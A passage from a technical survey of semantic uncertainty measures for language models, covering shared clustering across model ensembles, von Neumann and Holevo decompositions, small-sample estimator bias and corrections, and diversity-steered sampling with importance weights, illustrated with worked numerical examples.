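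Language models usually give every string at least a tiny probability, so true zeros are rare unless the system discards unlikely tokens. But even a finite semantic KL is hard to interpret. If each model in the Paris and Rome case moves a probability of 0.001 from its own most probable city to the other model's, the semantic KL is 3.05. If it moves one in a million instead, the semantic KL is 6.17, although a sample of a hundred answers would usually show no difference between the two cases. Mutual information changes only from 0.616 to 0.624. And if we estimate the probabilities by counting ten sampled answers from each model, each model's count for the other's most probable city will almost certainly be zero, which makes the estimated semantic KL infinite.

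Grouping strings by meaning can make an infinite KL divergence finite. If one model always writes "Paris" and another always writes "It's Paris", the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions over strings but zero over meanings.

### One set of clusters for all the models

All of these results assume that $\varphi$ is the same for every model. Clustering each model's answers separately is the easiest way to break this assumption. In the Paris and Rome case, each model would then have one cluster with probability 0.9 and one with 0.1. If a program matches the clusters by size, the two distributions look identical, and it reports a disagreement of zero instead of 0.624. If it instead treats clusters from different models as always distinct, the two models that agree on Paris and London score 0.693, the maximum for two models, instead of zero.

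Matching the clusters afterwards doesn't fully repair this. In the earlier example, the answers were "1998" (0.6), "October 1998" (0.3) and "1 October 1998" (0.1), and the entailment model accepts the middle answer as a match for either of the others. Suppose two models both give these probabilities. For the first model, the program starts with "1998" and puts "October 1998" in the same cluster, so the cluster probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. For the second, it starts with the full date and puts "October 1998" in that cluster instead, so the probabilities are 0.6 for "1998" and 0.4 for the full date. Even if the clusters are then matched correctly by their first members, the semantic mutual information is 0.063. The mutual information over strings is zero because the models are identical, so the semantic value comes entirely from "October 1998" changing clusters between models.

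The measure that *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes for systems of several language models depends on this point. In the paper's overview, each model's answers are sorted into clusters before a central program collects the cluster distributions. The formal definition instead sorts all the models' answers together into shared clusters, and the formula works only with this version.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, applies a similar formula to several versions of a question instead of several models. His program pools all the answers, clusters them once, and uses the same clusters for every version. He notes that the result can't be negative if every version has the same number of answers.

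Equal numbers of answers matter because pooling gives more weight to a group with more answers. Suppose one model gives eight answers, all Paris, and another gives two, one Paris and one Rome. The pooled answers are 90% Paris, with an entropy of 0.325. The unweighted average of the two models' entropies is 0.347, so subtracting it from the pooled entropy gives a negative estimate of mutual information. Averaging the two models' distributions with equal weights instead gives 75% Paris and a mutual information of 0.216.

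Wei and colleagues group programs by their outputs on test inputs, so a program's cluster does not depend on which other programs the models wrote. Ordinary text has no such simple rule, and pooling all the answers before clustering them is probably the best substitute. Pooling keeps the clusters the same across models, though a different order or a new batch of answers may still change them.

### Answers outside the clusters

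The map also has to assign every string to a category, including refusals and nonsense. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reserves an extra category for probability outside the meanings that the researcher has listed. Leaving these strings out and rescaling the remaining probabilities can hide a disagreement between models. Suppose one model answers Paris 80% of the time and London 20% of the time, while another refuses 90% of the time and splits its remaining answers in the same proportions. Without the refusals, the two distributions are identical and semantic mutual information is zero, but with a category for refusals it is 0.526.

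A single category for all unlisted answers can hide disagreement, because two models that give different unlisted answers would appear to agree. It would be safer to give refusals their own cluster and check what remains in the category.

### The same context, and weights one can defend

The meaning of an answer depends on the question, so a program has to judge all the answers in the same context. This is automatic when several models answer one question, but not when the ensemble is one model given several versions of the prompt. Suppose one version asks whether the capital of France is still Paris, and another asks whether it has changed. If the model answers "Yes" to both, the strings agree and their mutual information is zero, but the answers contradict each other. The split into meaning and wording fails because the string alone no longer determines the meaning. One solution is to have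 the model answer in full sentences, which a program can compare as answers to the original question.

Aichberger and colleagues' formula lets a string's cluster depend on the model. This makes no difference in their work, since they study one model at a time and their entailment test doesn't use the model's identity. Comparing models, however, requires a string to belong to the same cluster whichever model generated it.

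The weights $w_m$ should reflect how plausible each model is. In the Paris and Rome case, equal weights give 0.624, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.293. Equal weights are reasonable for models drawn from one posterior. Models from different companies have no shared posterior, so their weights are a judgement about how much to trust each one. Wei and colleagues use equal weights, which is simple, but adding a near-copy of one model then effectively counts that model twice.

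Sun and colleagues allow unequal weights but apply them inconsistently. Their measure adds the plain average of the models' semantic entropies to the weighted average of their KL divergences from the weighted mean. This sum equals the entropy of the averaged cluster distribution when the weights are equal, but it can be much larger when they are not. Suppose one model, with weight 0.9, is certain of Paris, and another, with weight 0.1, is evenly split between Paris and London. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.199, but the measure gives 0.476 because the first term gives the second model's entropy a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Using the weights in both terms would fix this.

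The weighted sum of KL divergences from each model to the weighted mean is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the whole set of models, although they also present this KL term as an asymmetric alternative to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The symmetric alternative they compare it with appears to be a different quantity, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each model and the mean.

Sun and colleagues also describe a procedure that uses the measure to adjust the weights. The score needs careful interpretation afterwards, because giving all the weight to one model always reduces semantic mutual information to zero without adding any knowledge about the answer.

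Finally, the formula needs enough samples from each model to estimate its cluster probabilities. Liang and colleagues report that common estimates of semantic entropy are too low. The errors in the two terms of the difference may not cancel.

### Replacing clusters with similarities

Clustering requires a yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as it separates "apple" from "house". Their method instead accounts for how similar the answers are in meaning.

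For $N$ sampled answers, it uses an $N \times N$ matrix $K$ whose entries show how similar each pair of answers is. In the simplest case, an answer's similarity to itself is 1, and the program divides all the entries by $N$ so that the diagonal adds up to one. The matrix must also have no negative eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along certain perpendicular directions, and here they always add up to one. We can therefore put them into the entropy formula as if they were probabilities. The result is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics:

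$$H_{VN}(K) = -\operatorname{Tr}(K\log K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, and zero eigenvalues contribute nothing. Hoche and colleagues interpret one dominant eigenvalue as a sign that the answers concentrate on a single direction of meaning, and roughly equal eigenvalues as a sign that they spread over several.

With two answers of similarity $r$, the matrix and its eigenvalues are

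$$K = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda = \frac{1+r}{2},\ \frac{1-r}{2}$$

If the answers have nothing in common, $r = 0$ and the entropy is 0.693, the same as for a fair coin. If they mean the same thing, $r = 1$ and the entropy is zero. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.325. For three equally common answers "apple", "granny smith" and "house", semantic entropy is log 3, or 1.099. If the first two have a similarity of 0.8 and the third is unrelated to them, the von Neumann entropy is 0.853.

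Nikitin and colleagues prove that this approach includes semantic entropy as a special case. In that case, the matrix entry for every pair of answers within a cluster is $p/n$, where $p$ is the cluster's probability and $n$ is its number of answers, and all entries between different clusters are zero. Each cluster then contributes one eigenvalue equal to $p$ and $n-1$ eigenvalues of zero. If nine of ten answers name Paris and one names London, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy, 0.325.

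### Building and testing the similarity matrix

The version of the method that worked best overall starts with an entailment model. The program checks each pair of answers in both directions and scores each direction 1 for entailment, 0.5 for a neutral result and 0 for a contradiction. The sum is the pair's weight, so two equivalent answers get 2 and two contradictory ones get 0. A year and a full date within that year get 1.5, because the date entails the year, but the year neither entails nor contradicts the date.

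These weights are the links of a network of answers. If $W$ is the matrix of weights and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their row sums, the network's Laplacian is $L = D - W$, and the program computes the heat kernel

$$K_t = e^{-tL}$$

The similarity of two answers depends on how much heat placed on one would reach the other after flowing along the links for a time $t$, including by indirect routes. The program then rescales the matrix of similarities so that its diagonal sums to one.

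The table compares the two entropies for ten answers, assuming the entailment model makes no mistakes. It uses $t = 0.3$, the paper's default, and the Laplacian defined above.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Von Neumann entropy with the heat kernel |
|---|---|---|
| All equivalent | 0 | 0.15 |
| Five with the year, five with the full date | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Five "Paris", five "Rome" | 0.69 | 1.37 |
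| Ten that all contradict one another | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The heat kernel distinguishes the second row from the third, which semantic entropy can't do. This would help with false alarms like the one about BSkyB's launch date. But the values can no longer be read simply as uncertainty about which meaning is right. Ten equivalent answers have positive entropy, and an even split between two cities has nearly twice the entropy of a fair coin. The values also depend on $t$, so this version is better for ranking questions than for measuring uncertainty in nats.

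Nikitin and colleagues tested the method on all 60 combinations of twelve models and five datasets, with ten answers per question. It performed better overall than the existing methods, including semantic entropy. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by Llama 2 70B Chat. The P(True) method prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Heat kernel |
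|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP (mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The improvement over semantic entropy is large, but on four of the five datasets P(True) came within 0.02 of the heat kernel, a difference no larger than the reported margins of error. The method did much better than other methods on models trained to follow instructions, but only slightly better on models without this training. All of these experiments measured the total uncertainty of one model at a time, without separating the sources of that uncertainty.

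### Splitting the von Neumann entropy

Similarities also allow a graded version of semantic mutual information. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, show that the standard decomposition works for any concave measure, meaning one for which mixing distributions never gives less than the average of their separate values. Von Neumann entropy has this property. Suppose each string $s$ has a vector $v(s)$ of length one, and similar answers have vectors that point in similar directions. The matrix for model $m$ is

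$$A_m = \sum_s p_m(s \mid x)\,v(s)\,v(s)^{\top}$$

and the decomposition is

$$H_{VN}\Big(\sum_m w_m A_m\Big) = \sum_m w_m H_{VN}(A_m) + \chi$$

The last term, $\chi$, is the Holevo information, another quantity from quantum information theory. It is never negative and measures how much the models' answers differ in meaning. If all the answers in a cluster have the same vector and different clusters have perpendicular vectors, it equals semantic mutual information. Walha and colleagues apply the same formula to different readings of a prompt instead of different models.

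For equally weighted samples, the non-zero eigenvalues of $A_m$ are those of the matrix of similarities between the sampled answers, divided by the number of answers. A program can therefore use one similarity matrix for each model's answers and one for all the models' answers together, without constructing $A_m$.

If two models each always give one answer and the answers have a similarity of 0.8, each model's entropy is zero and the Holevo information is 0.325. Clustering would give zero if it grouped the answers together and 0.693 if it separated them. A graded measure is less sensitive to borderline decisions, but it depends heavily on what the similarities capture. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.91 between embeddings of sentences that differed only in the key fact. If one model always names Darwin and the other always names Wallace in the same sentence, a similarity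 of 0.91 gives a Holevo information of only 0.18, while clustering that separated the two names would give 0.693.

Instead of sharing a partition, the pooled answers and each group must now share the same similarities. Azizi ensures this by using the same embedding model and similarity formula for both. The heat kernel doesn't guarantee this, because the similarity of two answers depends on the rest of the network. With $t = 0.3$, two equivalent answers have a similarity of 0.54 on their own but 0.98 when they are among ten equivalent answers.

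This can produce a meaningless negative value for disagreement. Suppose two models each give five answers, and all ten are equivalent. If a program builds a separate network for each model, each network has an entropy of 0.68, while the network of all ten answers has an entropy of 0.15. The difference that should measure disagreement is 0.15 − 0.68 = −0.53. To avoid this, the program can compute the similarities once for all ten answers and reuse them for each model.

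## Estimating semantic quantities from a few samples

The semantic measures described so far assume we know the exact probability of every meaning. In practice, we have to estimate these probabilities from a few sampled answers, often about ten per question. With so few answers, estimates of semantic entropy tend to be too low, and estimates of disagreement between models too high.

### Counting answers or adding up probabilities

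There are two common ways to estimate the semantic likelihood of a cluster. The counting estimate is the share of sampled answers that fall in the cluster. The probability-sum estimate adds up the model's probabilities for the distinct strings sampled in the cluster, then divides by the total for all distinct strings sampled, so that the clusters' shares add up to one. The second estimate needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial services don't always provide.

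Suppose a model has the following distribution over answers to the question about the capital of France, and we draw ten answers.

| Answer | Probability | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 5 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.20 | 2 |
| Longer answers naming Paris | 0.10 | 0 |
| "London" | 0.10 | 2 |
| "It's London" | 0.05 | 0 |
| "Lyon" | 0.10 | 1 |
| "Rome" | 0.05 | 0 |

The true semantic likelihoods are 0.70 for Paris, 0.15 for London, 0.10 for Lyon and 0.05 for Rome, and the semantic entropy is 0.914 nats. Counting samples gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three cities sampled, with an entropy of 0.802 nats. The sampled strings have probabilities of 0.6 for Paris, 0.1 for London and 0.1 for Lyon, totaling 0.8. Dividing each by 0.8 gives 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, with an entropy of 0.736 nats.

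The probability-sum estimate must add the probability of each distinct string only once. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the estimate as a sum over sampled answers. Taken literally, this formula would add the probability of "Paris" five times and raise the city's share to 0.89.

The better estimate depends on how many ways the model can word an answer. If it uses only three strings, the probability-sum estimate is exact once all three have appeared, while the counts still vary from sample to sample. But suppose a model answers Paris half the time, always in the same words, and Rome the other half, in a thousand equally likely wordings. If ten sampled answers contain Paris five times and five different wordings of Rome, the probability-sum estimate gives Paris a probability of 0.995, while counting gives the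 correct 0.5. Counting therefore seems safer for long answers, which can usually be worded in many ways.

Aichberger and colleagues compared adding up probabilities with counting samples in a simulation of four strings with probabilities of 0.15, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45, grouped into clusters with total probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Adding up probabilities was more biased with few samples, but its variance fell much faster. Before normalisation, the sum for the smaller cluster averages 0.124 with five samples and 0.186 with ten, while the counting estimate averages 0.25 at any sample size.

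### The dispute over the first estimator

To estimate semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues average the surprise of the clusters that appear in the sample:

$$\widehat{SE}(x) = -\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i \mid x)$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of distinct clusters seen. They call this estimator unbiased. Aichberger and colleagues object that it would be correct only if the clusters in the sum were drawn from the cluster distribution. The sum includes each cluster once, however often it was sampled.

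The original example shows that the objection is right. Paris has a semantic likelihood of 0.9 and London 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.325. Once both cities have appeared, the formula averages their surprises, 0.105 and 2.303, and gives 1.204. This is more than 0.693, the highest possible entropy for two outcomes, and further sampling doesn't reduce it. The estimate from ten answers averages 0.82, even when the cluster probabilities are known exactly. The formula also ranks questions wrongly, because it gives an even split between two cities only 0.693, although that split is more uncertain.

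Drawing an answer and noting its cluster samples directly from the cluster distribution, although Aichberger and colleagues say this is impossible. The problem is instead that the formula discards how often each cluster came up. Averaging the surprise over answers would fix this. For example, nine answers of Paris and one of London give 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325. This average is unbiased if we know the cluster probabilities, but in practice we have to estimate those too.

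Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, identify a different bias in the original method, caused by adding up string probabilities without normalising them. In the ten-answer example, this bias gives Paris 0.6 instead of 0.7.

The corrected estimator puts the estimated cluster probabilities into the ordinary entropy formula, which weights each cluster's surprise by its probability.

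Aichberger and colleagues tested the change on four OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using ten answers per question. The table shows the range of AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Dataset | Original estimator | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (full-sentence answers) | 0.405–0.512 | 0.781–0.896 |
| CoQA | 0.717–0.745 | 0.744–0.767 |
| TriviaQA | 0.781–0.824 | 0.804–0.838 |

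On short answers, the gain was 0.014 to 0.027, so the error in the formula did not greatly affect the original results. On TruthfulQA, the original estimator was worse than chance for three of the four models.

However, the score in these experiments differs slightly from the corrected formula. It uses normalised probabilities as weights but unnormalised ones inside the logarithm, because this worked better, according to the appendix. If $Z$ is the total probability of the distinct strings seen, the score equals the entropy of the normalised distribution plus $-\log Z$. In the ten-answer example, this is 0.736 + 0.223 = 0.959. The extra term raises the score when the sample covers little of the model's probability. This could explain part of the large gain on TruthfulQA, where the model can word each answer in many ways. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from fixing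 the weights.

### Why entropy estimates are too low

A sample can miss a meaning entirely. In the ten-answer example, Rome has a probability of 0.05, so a sample of ten answers misses it 60% of the time. McCabe and colleagues consider meanings whose probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With five such meanings, a sample of ten answers misses one on average.

The entropy estimate is too low on average even when every meaning appears. Counting gives the right cluster probabilities on average, but entropy is a concave function, so random errors in the probabilities lower its average value. To see by how much, expand $-p\log p$ around the true probability $p_c$ of each cluster. The estimate from $n$ answers has variance $p_c(1-p_c)/n$ and the second derivative is $-1/p_c$, so the average change is about

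$$-\frac{1}{2p_c}\cdot\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n} = -\frac{1-p_c}{2n}$$

Summing over $K$ clusters gives a bias of about $-(K-1)/(2n)$. For ten tosses of a fair coin, whose true entropy is 0.693 nats, this predicts an average estimate of 0.643, close to the exact average of 0.640. The Miller–Madow correction adds $(k-1)/(2n)$ to the estimate, where $k$ is the number of clusters seen, but this is too little if the sample has missed some clusters.

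### Estimating how many meanings are missing

McCabe and colleagues borrow a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many meanings appear only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared yet. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is $\hat C = 1 - f_1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $f_1$ is the number of clusters seen exactly once. Dividing the number of observed clusters, $k$, by $\hat C$ gives an estimate of the total number of meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size.

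In the ten-answer example, Lyon is the only meaning that appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of coverage is 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 meanings, but there are actually four. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the fraction of all meanings seen, whereas the Good–Turing formula estimates the fraction of the total probability that those meanings account for. Here the sample includes three-quarters of the meanings but 95% of the probability. Dividing by the Good–Turing estimate therefore tends to give too few meanings when some are rare.

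To correct the entropy, the Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each count-based probability $\hat p_i$ by the coverage, then divides each cluster's contribution by the chance that a cluster of that size would appear at all:

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\hat C\hat p_i\,\log(\hat C\hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C\hat p_i)^n}$$

The division gives more weight to the rare clusters that appeared, to account for similar ones that didn't. In the example, this raises the estimate from 0.802, which was too low, to 1.004, which is slightly too high.

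The Good–Turing method fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on the entailment probabilities between answers. Their hybrid uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the entailment-based one when every answer has a different meaning.

The experiments tested the methods with five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four datasets, including a new set of 131 questions with up to 722 acceptable kinds of answer. The true semantic entropy of such models is unknown, so an estimate from 100 answers and their probabilities stood in for it. With ten answers, the hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The largest improvement was on BioASQ's biomedical questions, where the error fell from 1.64–2.04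 for plain counting to 0.69–0.83. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.68 to 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the remaining errors on both datasets are still large.

### Keeping the missing probability as ignorance

The probability-sum estimate gives direct evidence of what a sample has missed, but normalising discards this evidence. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote a march for. The five sampled strings are two spellings of George VI, "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii". Their total probability is 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other, where each string is half as likely. After normalisation, the clusters have probabilities of 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125 in both scenarios, and the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats. The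 paper gives it as 2 bits, which is the entropy over the five strings rather than the four clusters.

Their method uses evidence theory, which can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Each cluster keeps the total probability of its sampled strings. The remaining 0.2 or 0.6 goes to the set of all possible meanings, since an unsampled string could name anyone already mentioned or somebody else. The probability of the vague answer "queen elizabeth" goes to a set containing Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth.

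To get a single number, the method divides each set's probability evenly among its members and computes the entropy. The example has five possible meanings: George VI, Elizabeth II, another Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anything else. When the missing probability is 0.2, each meaning gets 0.04, which raises George VI from 0.5 to 0.54. The entropy is then 1.27 nats, compared with 1.52 when 0.6 is missing, so the measure distinguishes the two cases.

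Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues ran 40 experiments, with ten models on four datasets. They took five samples per question and asked for answers that were as brief as possible. They report that the method significantly outperformed seven others at detecting wrong answers. The method uses string probabilities that include the end symbol and are not normalised for length, because otherwise the missing probability would be meaningless.

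The focus on short answers matters because an unsampled string can have the same meaning as a sampled one. Suppose a model always names Paris but can word its answer in thousands of ways. Five samples would cover almost none of the probability, so the method would split nearly all of it evenly between "Paris" and "anything else". The entropy would be close to 0.693 even though the model always names the same city.

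### What happens with very large samples

Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proves that an estimate based on spectral clustering approaches the true semantic entropy as the sample grows, even if the language model that judges whether answers share a meaning makes random errors. This judge links two answers with the same meaning with probability $p$, and two with different meanings with a lower probability $q$. The method represents these links as a network and groups the answers using eigenvectors of its Laplacian. With $n$ answers, the error caused by the judge shrinks roughly as $1/n$, while the error from the limited sample shrinks more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The result also requires the number of meanings to grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

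Liu tested the clustering on artificial sentences about a man's hobbies. Two sentences had the same meaning if they listed the same hobbies, in any order. The tests used 30, 50 or 70 sentences in two or three clusters, with six language models as judges. For four judges, the average entropy error was at most 0.08. For a Llama model that recognised only 17% of matching pairs, it was between 0.26 and 0.49. The method generally failed when $p - q$ was below 0.4. These errors are measured against the entropy from perfect clustering of the same sentences, so the tests don't measure the effect of meanings missing from the sample.

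The theorem is also of little use for samples of practical size. For four equally likely meanings and 1,000 answers, its bound on the error is more than 1.44 nats, while the highest possible entropy is 1.386 nats. The actual error would be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't justify using ten answers.

### Disagreement between identical models

Semantic mutual information is a difference between two entropies, and both estimates are too low, but not by the same amount. Suppose $M$ identical models each give $n$ answers over $K$ clusters. The true mutual information is zero. Each model's estimated entropy is too low by about $(K-1)/(2n)$. The averaged distribution uses all $Mn$ answers, so its entropy is too low by only about $(K-1)/(2Mn)$. Subtracting the models' average entropy therefore gives a positive result:

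$$\mathbb{E}[\hat I] \approx \frac{K-1}{2n} - \frac{K-1}{2Mn} = \frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2Mn}$$

With four clusters, five models and ten answers per model, this is 3 × 4 / 100 = 0.12 nats. The true semantic mutual information for the earlier pair of models, which gave Paris probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, was only 0.102 nats.

The bias also varies between questions. If five models all give the same answer every time, there is one cluster and no bias. If they all have the same distribution over six release dates for a film, the formula gives a bias of 0.20. So ambiguous questions will appear to cause disagreement even when the models agree completely. This undermines the main reason for using mutual information, which is to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge.

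The formula is an approximation that works best when each model is expected to give several answers in every cluster. With four clusters, five models and ten answers per model, it gives a bias of 0.12. The exact bias is about 0.14 if the clusters are equally likely, but about 0.04 if one cluster has a probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, because most samples then contain no answers from the rare clusters.

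The formula fails when there are many more meanings than answers. Suppose every sampled answer has a different meaning, as can happen with long answers and a strict entailment test. Each model's estimated entropy is then $\log n$ and that of the pooled answers is $\log(Mn)$, so the estimated mutual information is $\log M$, or 1.609 for five models. This is the highest possible value, and five copies of one model would give the same estimate. With 1,000 meanings, the formula would give about 40, far above this maximum.

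The formula also assumes that the models are identical. If one model always answers with one city and a second model always answers with another, the estimate of 0.693 has no bias.

### Correcting the disagreement score

The simplest correction is to subtract an estimate of the bias, using the number of clusters seen in place of $K$. This removes too little if many meanings are missing from the samples and too much if the models really differ. The corrected estimate can also be negative, and setting negative values to zero makes the average too high again.

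A shuffle test avoids the approximation. It keeps the answers and their clusters fixed, randomly reassigns the answers to models while keeping the number of answers per model the same, and recomputes the mutual information. Repeating this many times shows how much apparent disagreement would arise by chance if all the models had the same distribution. The test needs no new answers or comparisons.

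For example, suppose one model names Paris eight times and London twice, while another names each city five times. The estimated mutual information is 0.051. The average across all possible shuffles is 0.028, close to the 0.025 from the formula, and 35% of shuffles give at least 0.051, so the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

The average over shuffles is a good estimate of the bias only if the models are similar. If two models are each certain of a different city and each gives ten answers, subtracting this average lowers a correct estimate of 0.693 to about 0.67. It seems better to use the test to decide whether there is evidence of disagreement than to treat the corrected estimate as exact.

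Taking more samples from each model also reduces the bias, which is roughly proportional to $1/n$. To reduce it from 0.12 to 0.01, five models would need about 120 answers each. With a fixed budget of 50 answers and four clusters, the formula gives the following values.

| Models | Answers from each | Approximate bias | Highest possible mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
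| 5 | 10 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.27 | 1.39 |

The maximum stops rising at log 4, or 1.39, because mutual information can't exceed the highest possible entropy of the four clusters. Using more models improves the chance of finding real disagreement but also creates more false disagreement unless the budget grows too.

If token probabilities are available for all the models, the program can instead pool the distinct strings from every model, have each model score every string, and add up each model's probabilities within shared clusters. Identical models then get identical distributions, so their mutual information is exactly zero. Scoring a string also takes less computation than generating one. But like any probability-sum estimate, this one works well only if the pooled strings cover most of each model's probability.

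### Searching for rarer meanings

Ordinary sampling often repeats the same answer. For example, Aichberger and colleagues asked a model when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The model first answered 4 July 1776, which the benchmark counts as wrong, and five more ordinary samples gave the same date. Their method found 2 August 1776 on its first attempt, followed by four other dates.

The method, called Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG), starts from one complete answer and looks for a token whose replacement would change the meaning. It gives an inference model two copies of the answer and calculates how each token's embedding would have to change for the model to classify the pair as a contradiction. It then ranks possible replacements by the average of three scores:

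- how much the original token contributes to the meaning;
- how closely the replacement matches the change that would produce a contradiction;
- how probable the language model considers the replacement at that position.

The program makes the highest-ranked replacement, discards everything after it, and lets the language model finish the answer. A changed word doesn't always change the meaning. If the program replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" in an answer about who proposed relativity, a confident model may continue "didn't, but Albert Einstein did".

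On CoQA, SDLG produced 74% more semantic clusters than ordinary sampling after ten answers. It also used at least 15% to 33% less computation, depending on the dataset, because it reuses the beginning of the first answer. For the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA. The gains were much smaller on TriviaQA (0.831 to 0.840) and CoQA (0.767 to 0.768), where answers are short.

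### Correcting for the altered sampling

A search for unusual answers makes rare meanings look common, so a program can't simply count the results. Importance weights correct for this. If the altered sampler produces string $s$ with probability $q(s)$ and the model would produce it with probability $p(s)$, each sampled string gets the weight $p(s)/q(s)$:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s^{(n)}\in c]\,\frac{p(s^{(n)}\mid x)}{q(s^{(n)}\mid x)}$$

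The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the string belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.9 and "London" with probability 0.1, but the altered sampler produces each half the time. Each "Paris" gets a weight of 1.8 and each "London" a weight of 0.2, so a sample with five of each gives the correct probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Ten answers drawn from the original model would include no "London" 35% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for ten from the altered sampler.

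The correction is valid only if $q$ is known and gives a positive probability to every string the model could produce. SDLG chooses its replacement deterministically, so $q$ is hard to calculate. Aichberger and colleagues use the model's probability for the replacement token as the weight. This assumes that SDLG would have changed the same position no matter how the original answer had continued. They call this a strong assumption that needs further investigation.

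Park and Cho's method has a better-defined $q$, because it alters the probability of every token as the model writes. It lowers the log-probability of a possible next token in proportion to how closely the text so far, with that token added, matches the most similar earlier answer:

$$\log \tilde q(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda\,\max_{s\in S}E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of earlier answers, $E$ is the average entailment probability in the two directions, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Rescaling these values gives the sampler's token probabilities, and their product is $q$ for the whole answer. Park and Cho fine-tuned the inference model slightly to judge unfinished sentences. The program divides the importance weights by their sum, so the cluster probabilities add up to one.

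They tested the sampler with 16 answers per question. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B-Instruct.

| Dataset | Ordinary sampling | SDLG | Park and Cho's sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmbigQA | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The reported standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.05, so several of these differences are uncertain. Park and Cho also suspect that their simplified handling of different tokenisations weakened SDLG. Their own sampler must generate answers one after another because each depends on the earlier ones, while SDLG can complete its alternatives in parallel.

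Unequal weights also make some answers count for much more than others. A common summary of this is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the ten answers with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, it is 6.1. In Park and Cho's experiments, it stayed above 40% of the number of answers, or about six out of 16. The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because the altered sampler can still estimate a rare meaning's probability more precisely than ordinary sampling.

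Importance weights don't remove the small-sample bias of mutual information. Park and Cho also estimate the mutual information between a model's first answer and a second answer it gives after seeing the first. With ordinary sampling, if the two answers are independent, counting $N$ pairs over $K$ meanings overestimates the mutual information by about $(K-1)^2/(2N)$. For four meanings and 16 pairs, this is 0.28 nats. Their additional correction, based on the model's own log-probabilities, is meant to reduce the variance of the estimate, not this bias.

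When comparing several models, diverse generation may be most useful for building the pooled list of strings that every model scores. The probability-sum estimate doesn't depend on how the program found a string, so it needs no importance weights. Every model assigns a probability to each string, even one that only a single model would normally generate. For long answers, though, even a very diverse list would cover only a small part of each model's probability, so counting many ordinary samples is probably still safer.

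## Using several models as the source of disagreement

Mutual information requires at least two models that could have written the answer. If there is only one, learning which model wrote the answer adds no information, so $H(C \mid x)$ equals $H(C \mid \Theta, x)$ and their difference, the mutual information, is zero for every question. Drawing more answers from that model only improves the estimate of its semantic entropy.

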